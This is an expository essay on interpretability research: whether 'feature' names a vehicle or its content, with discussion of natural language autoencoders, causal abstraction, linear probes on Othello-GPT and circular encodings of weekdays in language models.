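In a newer family of methods, a language model describes activations in ordinary language. *Patchscopes* (2024) inserts an activation vector into a prompt and has the model continue the text. *LatentQA* (2024) trains a model to answer questions about activations, using questions whose answers are known from the original text. *Activation Oracles* (2025) extends this to models that can take any question about an activation.

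Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a method that does not use the questions. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation vector h in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor reads only the description and outputs a vector ĥ. Training reduces the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². To keep the descriptions readable, the researchers first train both copies on Claude-written summaries of the text leading up to each activation.

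An NLA gives some information about the vehicle, because the researcher knows which layer and token the vector came from. But a vector with thousands of entries has components along countless directions, and as Šekrst and Geld note, nobody can determine which part of the vector led to which part of the description. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes giving activations from several layers and tokens at once to the model that writes the description. This may improve its answers, but the content could then be in any of those layers or tokens.

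Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some of their descriptions by steering. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break was already full of rabbits, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme before starting the second line. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then steered the model with the difference between the two resulting vectors, Δ:

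h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the steering strength. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The researchers started from a difference in content and used the reconstructor to produce a matching direction. The result is good evidence that this direction affects the choice of rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the original activation contained a plan to write "rabbit", since adding a direction for mice might make a model write "mouse" regardless of any earlier plan. They also changed the animal, the rhyme and the food together, so the experiment can't separate the parts of the direction that carry each.

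A description can also get the content wrong and still lead the reconstructor to the right vector, because training compares only vectors, without testing whether the words are true. This is Šekrst and Geld's main objection. In the rabbit experiment, the descriptions referred to an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", which was not in the prompt. False claims about the input remained about as common throughout training.

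The post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a more extreme case. The researchers began training an NLA with deliberately bad guesses, such as that a baking recipe was about dogs. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as one that started from plausible guesses, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. The verbaliser and the reconstructor could apparently use "dogs" as a code for recipes. If this also happens in larger models, accurate reconstruction shows that a description identifies the vector, but not that the words express the vector's content.

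There is some evidence that ordinary NLAs do better than this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions and found that removing true claims worsened reconstruction more than removing false ones, although the difference was noisy.

Another worry is that the descriptions might contain only information that one could learn from the text the model was reading. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found this to be true for some of the tasks earlier researchers had used to evaluate such methods. But *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment in which the model Qwen3-8B judged things like a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language. With almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, it was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of four to eight activations than when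 it read the text itself. The verbaliser's only input was the activations, so the activations must have carried some information about the writers. As with a successful probe, this doesn't show whether Qwen uses the information when it processes the text.

### Kinds of content, and attitudes

Even if everyone said "vehicle" and "content", the word "content" would still cover several kinds of thing. The content of a vehicle could be an object, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, a property, such as being large, or a proposition, such as that the Golden Gate Bridge is large. Only propositions can be true or false. Chalmers argues that interpretability researchers mostly look for the parts of propositions and that this is not enough. If a model's vehicles for *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

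An SAE can't avoid this problem by having a latent for every proposition. With ten thousand people and ten thousand towns, there are a hundred million propositions about who lives where, but the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had only 34 million latents. Models are more likely to combine vehicles for people and places.

Chalmers describes a 2024 study in which Feng and colleagues looked for such combinations. They trained one probe to find people's names in a short text and another to find countries. A third probe matched each name to its country, using an earlier discovery that the vectors for two things that belong together share their values in a particular subspace. Together, the probes could recover, for example, that Greg lives in Italy. The study begins to answer how simple vehicles combine, though only for kinds of fact that the researchers had chosen in advance.

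One also needs to know what a system does with a proposition. Chalmers gives the example of a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a goal of 70. Once the room reaches 70, the thermostat's reading and setting have the same content, that the temperature is 70 degrees. But the thermostat adjusts its reading to fit the room and uses its setting to change the room. Philosophers call these ways of relating to a proposition attitudes. Belief and desire are the most familiar ones, and Chalmers extends the term to simpler states so that it can apply to systems without minds.

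The thermostat uses the reading and the setting differently, but labels that give only their content would leave this difference out. The same omission could be serious in an AI system. A system that represents an earthquake might be recording that one has happened, supposing that one happens in order to plan for it, or aiming to cause one.

Chalmers suggests that the latents researchers call features may include some that represent objects, properties or propositions, and others that encode attitudes. The Rwanda latent plausibly represents an object, a latent for unsafe code might represent the proposition that the code is unsafe, and another latent might encode the model's uncertainty, which is more like an attitude. The "sycophancy" latent is active when Claude flatters the user, but it may not represent sycophancy. A person can be sycophantic without having the concept, and perhaps a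 model can too. In that case the label describes Claude's behaviour rather than anything the latent represents.

Researchers already disagree about attitudes when they interpret experiments. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked it for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even one. As in the rabbit experiment, they edited NLA descriptions, this time changing the reward for even numbers to a penalty, and steered the model with the difference. It gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector. Because the edit replaced only the talk of reward, the result is harder to explain as a simple boost to a word in the description. They took the result as evidence that the NLA had captured the model's "latent belief" about the situation.

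Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the answer, but reply that the steering would have had the same effect if the state represented the task instructions or were a disposition to produce a particular output. We would need to know how the model uses the state in other situations to decide between these explanations, for instance whether it combines the information about rewards with different goals.

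Chalmers acknowledges that belief and desire may be crude categories for AI systems and that researchers may have to devise better ones. It is also unclear whether networks have distinct mechanisms for different attitudes. Williams and colleagues call this an important question that few people have investigated.

### What the argument leaves standing

None of this shows that any particular research result is wrong. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* gives examples of inconsistent wording but none of an experiment that went wrong because of it. Olah and colleagues' evidence that certain neurons detect curves would be just as strong if they had never used the word "feature". The sentence "Claude has no Enfield feature" could mislead a reader, but that would not cast doubt on the SAE it describes. The ambiguity can hide an assumption, as it did when Olah estimated the number of undiscovered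 features from the number of things Claude knew about, but a hidden assumption may still be true.

One reader liked Williams's post but doubted that it would change anyone's habits. The reader also suggested that the in-the-model and in-the-world senses might not be the most confusing pair, and thought it was harder to keep track of whether researchers had found a feature through its local statistical properties or through its effect on the whole computation. An SAE relies on statistical patterns in one layer's activations, while ablation measures changes in the output. A latent that fits the patterns well may have little effect on the output. Both methods find vehicles, so researchers who adopted Williams's terms would still need to say which method they had used.

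## Two cases for leaving the word undivided

The word "word" also covers both a vehicle and its content, a string of letters together with what the string means, and few people object. "Glorp" isn't an English word because it has no meaning, and the smell of your grandmother's kitchen isn't one because no string of letters stands for it. One could defend "feature" on the same grounds, as the name for a vehicle and its content together. Some researchers instead define a feature by its part in the model's computation, and don't require it to stand for anything outside the model. If either view is right, there may be no need to divide the word.

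### A feature as a matched pair

A vehicle and its content explain little about a model's behavior unless we consider them together. An activation space contains infinitely many directions, and most of them don't help explain why the model behaves as it does. Similarly, a photograph of a cat has countless properties, such as the number of hairs on the left ear, and most of them make no difference to an image classifier. To explain why the classifier answered "cat", we need a vehicle and a content that belong together, such as a direction that is active because there are whiskers in the photograph.

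The reader who doubted that *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* would change anyone's habits gave a related reason not to worry. In both senses, the reader wrote, a feature is a part that combines with other parts to make a whole. Directions add up to an activation vector, and ears, whiskers and fur make up the look of a cat. If every part of the cat has exactly one direction, it hardly matters whether someone uses "feature" to mean the part or the direction. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks were like this, so their loose wording did little harm.

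Barez and colleagues include both a structure and a concept in their definition of a feature, but they still need a separate symbol for each because structures and concepts don't always match one to one. A polysemantic neuron responds to more than one concept, and a single concept, such as refusal, may have several structures. Similarly, the word "bank" has a financial meaning and a riverside one, and a dictionary can only explain this by listing the meanings separately from the spelling.

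Using "feature" for the pair of a direction and its content also makes it unclear what a model lacks when it lacks a feature. If Claude "has no Enfield feature" in this sense, it might lack the content or only a direction dedicated to it. We have to talk about the content and the direction separately to say which.

The direction and the curve form a pair because the direction's function is to represent curves, not because the two always occur together. In the network with five variables and two dimensions, a red picture with a dog's snout activated the direction for curves, although there was no curve. If the feature existed only while the direction was active and a curve was present, the network would have lacked a curve feature at that moment and would not have misrepresented anything. The direction keeps its function even when it activates by mistake.

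### A map from an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple description of a system matches a detailed one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. A researcher writes down an algorithm the network might be following, with variables that people understand, and then looks for a part of the network that plays the role of each variable. This is the most precise version of the matched pair so far, so it is a good test of whether the pair makes the distinction unnecessary.

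*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of pictures, such as two shapes and two faces, and must judge whether the two pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm has three variables. B₁ records whether the shapes match, B₂ records whether the faces have the same expression, and C records whether B₁ and B₂ agree.

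They also describe a small network that follows this algorithm. It receives the four pictures as numbers, x₁ to x₄, with 1 for a smile and 0 for a frown, for instance. Its first hidden layer computes four more numbers:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

If the faces match, h₃ and h₄ are both zero. If the faces differ, one is positive and the other is zero. So B₂ corresponds to whether h₃ equals h₄, and B₁ to whether h₁ equals h₂. The remaining layers compute whether the two pairs agree.

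To test the match, a researcher can use an interchange intervention, which takes the values of some part of the network from a run on one input and inserts them into a run on another. Suppose the shapes match and the faces differ, so that the input is 1, 1, 1, 0. The hidden numbers are 0, 0, 1, 0 and the network answers no. In a run where the faces match, h₃ and h₄ are both 0. When the researcher inserts these two zeros into the original run, the network answers yes. The algorithm also answers yes if we change B₂ from "different" to "same" and leave B₁ alone.

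The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if this works for every intervention that has a counterpart in the algorithm:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network and ω(i) is its counterpart in the algorithm. The function τ translates the network's state into values for the algorithm's variables. The equation requires that we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and apply it to the algorithm. Real matches are seldom perfect, so researchers measure interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interchange interventions for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes this measure.

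Trained networks are also less tidy than this one. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the task, no grouping of neurons matched the algorithm, but rotating the activation space of a hidden layer revealed a match. Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation and produces a list of pairs, each consisting of a variable from the algorithm and a subspace of the network's activations.

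### Where the contents come from

According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the matched variables must have equivalent causal roles and information content. We still need to distinguish vehicle from content under causal abstraction, because the variable in the algorithm isn't a content. B₂ takes the values 0 and 1, and nothing in the algorithm ties it to faces. If we swap the faces for arrows that point up or down, the algorithm stays the same, but B₂ now records whether the arrows point the same way.

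Geiger and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the network's inputs and outputs already have contents, and they set aside how those contents arose. If x₃ and x₄ represent facial expressions, then B₂'s position in the algorithm gives it the content that the two expressions are the same. The pair h₃ and h₄ matches B₂ in the network, so it inherits this content. The map therefore only passes on contents that the inputs and outputs already have. Geiger and colleagues describe all this in terms of vehicles and contents.

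*Causal Abstraction*, by contrast, uses "feature" for vehicles alone. It defines "modular features" as variables that one can reach by a reversible redescription of the network and intervene on separately. Interventions on two different variables must have the same result in either order, and a later intervention on a variable must override an earlier one. Neurons and orthogonal directions both qualify, whether or not they represent anything. The theory therefore still needs contents, in addition to features in the network and variables in the algorithm.

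Misrepresentation is harder to fit into the map. Suppose a network follows the algorithm except that it treats one pair of different faces as the same, and so gives the wrong answer. It seems natural to say that it misrepresents those faces. But a second algorithm, identical except that it lists this pair under "same", would match the network perfectly, and by that algorithm the network made no mistake in following its rule. Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation, at least in the middle of a network, seems to depend on preferring a less accurate algorithm to a more accurate one. We might prefer the original for good reasons that come from outside the map, either because it is simpler and predicts more or because some larger system treats the network's answer as an error and corrects it.

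A match can also exist where there is little reason to speak of representation. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit in which one variable, D₁, records whether the shapes match, and another, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four pictures. The output equals D₂ and does not depend on D₁. We can still map the original algorithm onto this circuit by reading B₁ from D₁, and B₂ from whether D₁ and D₂ agree. But to imitate a change in B₁, we would have to fix D₁ and also rewire D₂ so that it depended only on the faces. The vehicle for "the shapes match" would then be an operation on the circuit, and Geiger and colleagues accept that many people would deny that the circuit follows the algorithm.

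Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a far more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Under fairly weak assumptions, one can match any network to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the map between them may be. They also tested this on the task of identifying which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. With flexible enough maps, they reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights. An untrained model has no vehicles whose function is to track people, so a perfect match can't be enough to make something a representation. Simpler maps sufficed as training went on, which suggests that a map's simplicity is part of the evidence for representation.

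Geiger and colleagues accept that all these networks implement the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map lets a researcher control them. They add that a good explanation should also predict new cases. If a child who passes the test with faces has a vehicle for sameness in general, she should also pass with arrows. If she fails, they would conclude that her vehicle represented at most sameness within a limited domain. Her failure would change our view of the vehicle's content, even if we had located the vehicle perfectly.

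### A feature as a unit of computation

When asked for a definition, interpretability researchers tend to say that features are the basic variables or operations of the algorithm a network follows. A former researcher in the field contrasts this with two other uses of the word. In practice, people usually mean a noticeable property of the input that the model represents, where they can change the representation to alter the model's behaviour in a sensible way. In theoretical work, they often just assume a list of features and feed it to the network, as Elhage and colleagues did.

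The practical definition describes a content that has a vehicle, and the theoretical definition describes input variables that are also contents. The algorithmic definition is more radical, because a variable can be essential to an algorithm without representing anything outside the algorithm.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) start from something close to the algorithmic definition. They suggest using "feature" for the relevant variables in a model's computation, and compare these variables to subatomic particles, which physicists also had to posit before they could discover them. But they later write that representations are "representations of a feature" and correspond to features of the input data, which makes these features contents.

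Finding the variables of an algorithm is difficult even in a tiny network. Researchers have spent years on small networks that do clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 is 2. At first, they described one part of such a network as multiplying sines and cosines, because this fitted its behaviour on every possible input. Later, one of them proposed that it gets the product from two approximate squares, using the identity

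xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

Later still, they found that it was approximating an integral. The network gave the same answers throughout, and only the explanation of how it computed them changed. The former researcher thinks toy networks like these are the only networks in which anyone can definitely claim to have found an algorithm's true basic operations.

Lewis Smith, who proposed saying "SAE latent" instead of "feature", argues that some of these variables would have no meaning in terms of the input or the output. His example is a loop counter. Suppose a program doubles a number five times. It needs a counter that goes up by one after each doubling and stops the program at 5. The counter takes the same values whether the program starts with 3 or with 7, so a researcher who tried to label it by looking for the inputs that activate it most strongly would find that all inputs activate it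 equally.

Smith does not claim to have found such a counter in a language model, but he would be surprised if there were no variables like it, unless a model can do only shallow computations in a single pass. A latent for the third item in a list would be easier to label, because the list is in the text. Smith is criticizing the common practice of judging latents one at a time, by how well people can interpret the inputs that activate them.

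The counter does show that *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* defines content too narrowly, as something external to the model. But the counter still has a content, which is the number of doublings so far. Geiger and colleagues give three conditions for representing a property: the vehicle must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in its task, and the vehicle must be able to misrepresent the property. The counter meets all three. If we change it from 2 to 4 after the second doubling, the program doubles once more and stops at 24. The answer is wrong because the counter misrepresented how many doublings had taken place. So contents can concern the system's own processing, and we still need to distinguish the number stored in the counter from the number of doublings it stands for.

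A content can also be an instruction. The program stops when the counter reaches 5, so we could describe the content as "carry on" below 5 and "stop" at 5. Bubble sort, an example in *Causal Abstraction*, has many variables like this. The algorithm goes through a list repeatedly, comparing neighbours and swapping any that are in the wrong order. Each comparison has its own variable, whose content we could describe as "these two are in the wrong order" or as "swap these two". After the first pass, these variables concern a partly sorted list that is neither the input nor the output. An instruction can be the wrong one to give at a particular point, even though it isn't true or false.

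Some parts of a computation have no content of either kind. The bias of −0.31 in the network with five variables affects every output, but it is the same for every input, so it carries no information about which variables are on. Anyone who calls such numbers features is using the word for more than representations, and would have to say so.

### Meaning as use, and knowledge without a vehicle

Smith also holds that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network, adapting a remark by the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. He found an example while studying how small language models from the Pythia family handle relative clauses. Several SAE latents seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but when he looked at the texts that activated these latents most strongly, many of them appeared to have a much more specific role. Smith doesn't think this makes the narrower reading correct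 in the sentences he was studying, where the latents marked number.

If Smith is right, one vehicle can have different contents in different circuits, and no single label will fit it everywhere. This is an objection to labels and to the assumption that each vehicle has one permanent content. Vehicles still have contents on Smith's view, because a vehicle's use determines what it means.

His more serious challenge to the matched pair comes from Dennett. In Dennett's sense, a system represents something tacitly when it has complex abilities that depend on some piece of knowledge, but no part of it stands for that knowledge. A chess player who knows that knights move in an L shape may well have an inner picture of the board, but she still has to decide how the knight can move on it. She might look up an explicit rule, but then something has to apply the rule, and that something can't always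 be another rule. At some point there must be machinery that moves knights correctly without consulting a rule.

Another of Smith's examples is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It might choose one move over another because the positions it reached in a very deep search were better on average. In some sense the program then contains the information that the move is stronger, and it must record the choice somewhere, but it may have no state that represents the reasons for the choice.

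The case for the matched pair relied partly on the claim that a content without a vehicle is not in the model. Tacit knowledge is a counterexample, or close to one. Under strict definitions of a representation, such as an internal state with the job of carrying information, the chess player's machinery does not represent the rule about knights. Smith finds such definitions a little restrictive, though he doesn't think much depends on them. Either way, a model could know how knights move and have no vehicle for the rule. Reporting that it "has no feature for knight moves" would wrongly suggest that it lacks this knowledge.

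The same gap weakens the inference from what a model can output to how many features it has. Olah drew this inference about places in San Francisco. Smith says it is valid if each piece of a model's knowledge requires a dedicated direction, but he doubts that it does. Tacit knowledge also matters for a proposal to make AI systems safe by listing and checking all their features. Many animals behave as if they had the goal of spreading their genes because many separate habits together produce that result, and no part of the animal need represent the goal. A complete list of an AI system's explicit representations could miss a goal of this kind. Smith accepts that networks represent many interesting things explicitly, so a search for worrying representations may still find some.

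### Blue eggs and red cubes

Even when a layer represents things explicitly, we may not be able to tell from the algorithmic definition how many features it has. The former researcher who listed the three definitions imagines a model that has to identify which of four kinds of object are in a picture: blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes. In this example, we have tested the model on twenty pictures, and one of its layers seems to record colour and shape.

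Let u be the direction for colour and v the direction for shape. The activation vector for a picture is then roughly

a = c·u + s·v

where c is 1 for blue and −1 for red, and s is 1 for an egg and −1 for a cube. A blue egg gives u + v and a red cube gives −u − v. But we could just as well say that the layer has four directions, one for each kind of object, and that the direction for blue eggs happens to be u + v. We could even give each of the twenty pictures a direction of its own.

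| Description of the layer | Number of variables | What is active for a blue egg |
|---|---|---|
| Properties | 2 | Colour and shape, both at 1 |
| Kinds of object | 4 | "Blue egg" only |
| Memorised cases | 20 | The entry for that picture only |

Some interventions also have the same effect under both descriptions. To turn a red cube into a blue cube, we can change c from −1 to 1, or we can switch off "red cube" and switch on "blue cube". Either way, the vector goes from −u − v to u − v, and the next layer receives the same numbers.

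Real objects would have other properties that help the model a little. A furry surface might make a blue egg more likely, and a slightly translucent surface might make a blue cube more likely. Colour and shape alone would miss this information, while twenty directions would capture all of it for the twenty pictures. An SAE might learn four latents instead of two, or twenty instead of four, because it would reconstruct the vectors better with fewer latents active at a time.

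Each description has its uses. If the model treats all blue eggs alike, we can check four cases instead of every possible picture. Separate entries are the right description for facts that a model has memorised, such as celebrities' birthdays. The former researcher therefore places features on a spectrum from memorised cases, through groups of similar cases, to the true variables of an algorithm.

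The descriptions can still lead to different predictions about new inputs. Suppose the training data contained no red eggs. If the model represents colour and shape separately, a red egg should produce −u + v, and the next layer may well be able to use that. If it learned each kind of object as a separate case, we have no reason to expect a sensible result. The choice between two variables and four is partly a matter of convenience, but it also involves a prediction we can test, as with the child and the arrows.

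When an argument about features becomes confused, the former researcher advises asking what computations the network performs, and what the components would be in a compact description that suits our purpose. This is good advice for choosing among candidate vehicles, but we still need to ask about content. The network trained on snouts and the one trained on wheels perform exactly the same computation, so to predict which of them will react to a photograph of a car, we also need to know what their variables stand for.

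## Whether the form of an encoding shows what is encoded

The network trained on snouts and the one trained on wheels both store their five variables as directions spaced evenly around a circle, so we can't tell from the format which network represents wheels. That pair is artificial, but in trained language models, too, vehicles often have shapes that seem to match their contents. For example, several models encode the days of the week in order around a circle, which might suggest that they represent the week as a cycle. Researchers also reason in the other direction, from what a network must represent to how it represents it. Since a vehicle need not share properties with its content, both inferences need other support.

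### A claim about vehicles that depends on a list of contents

The linear representation hypothesis is a claim about the format of an encoding. It holds that networks encode the variables they use as directions in activation space. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) traces the evidence back to word embeddings in 2013 and to a 2016 study of vision models. In that study, linear probes could read properties such as the presence of a cat or a dog more easily the deeper the layer.

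In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith distinguishes the weak hypothesis that networks represent "some or many" of the features they use as directions from the strong hypothesis that they represent all or nearly all of them that way. Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong one much more speculative, since finding many linear representations is not strong evidence that a network has no other kind. In a later comment, Smith allowed that even "some or many" might go a little beyond the evidence, which fairly uncontroversially shows only that one can often find things a network represents with a direction.

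Neither version requires that people can understand what the directions represent. Smith's loop counter could have its own direction, and a familiar variable could be encoded in a more complicated format.

But both versions are about "some" or "all" features, and here the features are contents, the things a network represents. Whether all of them have their own directions depends on which contents we count. Elhage and colleagues made this point about a layer that encodes the area of a square linearly and its side length non-linearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) give a similar example in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Suppose a network that computes the gravitational force between two objects has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between them. The neuron encodes distance non-linearly, but it encodes squared distance,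 the quantity in Newton's law, linearly. Nanda and colleagues conclude that what counts as a natural feature may be "in the eye of the beholder".

When a neuron can be described as representing either a distance or its square, neither description seems more correct than the other. The distance is 4 exactly when the squared distance is 16, so both descriptions are true in the same situations. Switching between them can change whether we count the neuron for or against the linear representation hypothesis, but it doesn't change any prediction about the network. In other cases, the candidate contents carry different information, and researchers can be wrong about which one a network represents.

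### Black and white, or mine and yours

Researchers ran into this problem with the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves such as "A4". They gave it neither the board nor the rules. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. It could not have done this just by memorising games, because the error rate was still 0.02 per cent when they removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four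 possible opening moves.

Keeping track of the board would make legal moves easier to predict, so Li and colleagues looked for the board in Othello-GPT's activations. They trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the 512 numbers that a layer produces. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. It misclassified more than 20 per cent of squares in every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29 per cent for a network with random weights. A non-linear probe, which had a small hidden layer, misclassified only 1.7 per cent in the best layer, but at least 25 per cent on the random network. They concluded that Othello-GPT's representation of the board appears "nonlinear in an essential way".

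They also showed that the model used what the non-linear probe had found. They adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The intervention worked just as well on boards that could never arise in a legal game.

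Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on the same trained network to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy of each kind of probe across the layers.

| Probe | Categories | Accuracy across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2 to 75.0 per cent |
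| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 63.4 to 98.7 per cent |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9 to 99.6 per cent |

A little algebra explains the first and third rows. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let p be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. The disc is black when m and p are equal. Suppose a layer stores m and p along two directions, and a linear probe computes the score am + bp + k, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. There are two ways for a disc to be black:

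a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0

Adding these gives 2k > 0. There are also two ways for it to be white:

a − b + k < 0 and −a + b + k < 0

Adding these gives 2k < 0, which is a contradiction, so no choice of weights will work, even though the layer contains everything needed to work out the colour. A non-linear probe succeeds because it can multiply m by p.

This also explains why the linear probes were wrong 20 to 23 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues report that a probe that always output "empty" would be wrong about 47 per cent of the time, so just under half of the squares are occupied. A linear probe can easily detect whether a square is occupied. If it did so perfectly but chose the colour of each disc at random, it would be wrong about 23.5 per cent of the time. The actual probes did only slightly better than this, so they had recovered little information about colour.

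Nanda and colleagues used the same type of probe on the same network as Li and colleagues, but they got a different answer about how it encodes the board because they had a different hypothesis about what it encodes. Li and colleagues were right that the network does not encode colours linearly, but wrong to assume that colours were the contents to look for, a danger that Nanda and colleagues call "projecting our preconceptions". *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), which repeated this kind of research on seven families of language models, summarises the episode by saying that linear probes also work "if trained slightly differently". That description omits the change in hypothesis about the content.

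The new categories make sense in hindsight. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for legal moves depend only on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's. If every disc changed colour and the turn passed to the other player, the legal moves would be the same.

Still, the success of a linear probe doesn't establish that ownership is the content, because a probe with different categories might do equally well. Interventions are better evidence, but a single successful one can't distinguish ownership from colour, because at any one moment changing a disc from black to white also changes it from mine to yours, or the reverse. Nanda and colleagues provided stronger evidence by using the same "mine" vector for a given square in different positions. Adding it has to make the disc black when black is to move and white when white is to move,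 whereas a fixed vector for black would have the wrong effect on white's turns. In 1,000 test positions, which presumably included both players' turns, adding such vectors to flip a disc left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without an intervention. They also found that some attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the sequence, attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. Such heads would be less useful in a network that tracked colours.

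They then found a direction for whether the latest move flipped a given disc, a content that Li and colleagues had not considered. Subtracting this direction reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49 in their test. The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is hard to confirm even for this small network, because nobody has a complete list of what the network represents.

### The week as a circle

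A direction can also be too simple a vehicle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for contents that a language model encodes in two or more dimensions at once. They call such an encoding irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into parts that vary independently or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, and separate directions for different breeds of dog might be parts that never occur together. The two coordinates of a point on a circle are not independent, because knowing how far to the right the point is leaves at most two possible heights, and this remains true however the circle is rotated.

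They searched for these encodings with SAEs. They grouped latents that had similar directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time and inspected the results. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, three of the 1,000 groups showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. In Mistral 7B, a larger and more recent model, they found circles for days and months.

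The circle for days raises the problem of counting contents again. Put Monday at the angle 0 and each following day one seventh of a turn further on:

day number t ↦ (cos(2πt/7), sin(2πt/7))

Suppose a model represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a unit circle. We could say that the circle encodes one variable, the day, which no single direction can represent. We could also say that it encodes two numbers, the cosine and sine of the day's angle, each of which has its own direction. Or we could count seven contents, "it is Monday", "it is Tuesday" and so on. The projection onto Monday's direction is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and negative for the other four days, so a bias of −0.7 followed by a ReLU leaves a positive number only for Monday. A linear probe with a suitable threshold can read each of the seven contents, so each is linear in that sense.

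Olah points out in Anthropic's research notes that if we choose one point on a curve in advance, there is always a direction for it. He describes the curve as something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features, none of which is special. The success of a probe for Mondays therefore doesn't show whether the model stores the days separately or on a circle.

Engels and colleagues therefore wanted to know whether models use the circle. They gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", covering every combination of starting point and number.

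| Model | Days, correct out of 49 | Months, correct out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing would give 7 correct answers for the days and 12 for the months, so GPT-2 did no better than chance even though it has both circles. Someone who saw only the circles might have expected GPT-2 to be able to count days.

In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, Engels and colleagues fitted a circle to the activations at the name of the day. They then moved the model's state to the point for a different day and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average value. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as copying in all of the layer's activations from a prompt about the other day. The plane therefore carried nearly all the information about the day that the model needed for its answer.

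They then tried points that don't correspond to any day, varying the angle and the distance from the centre, up to twice the circle's usual radius. The results suggested that Mistral encodes the day in the angle. The intervention also worked in Mistral when they used the plane that the SAE had found instead of one fitted for the task. In layer 8, the new answer scored on average 2.01 higher than the original answer with the SAE's plane and 2.58 higher with the fitted one. When they used the same two planes in layer 6, the SAE's plane still gave an advantage of 2.32, but the fitted one had no useful effect. The circle is therefore not just a product of fitting a circle to these prompts.

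There is also some evidence that the circle represents time continuously. Phrases such as "very early on Monday" produced points closer to Sunday, and phrases such as "very late on Monday" produced points closer to Tuesday. Olah had suggested this check for telling a curve from a set of separate directions.

However, the same two models almost always failed on prompts like "5 + 3 (mod 7)", although adding days of the week is the same arithmetic. If we had inferred the vehicle from the structure of the content, we would have expected the same mechanism to handle both problems.

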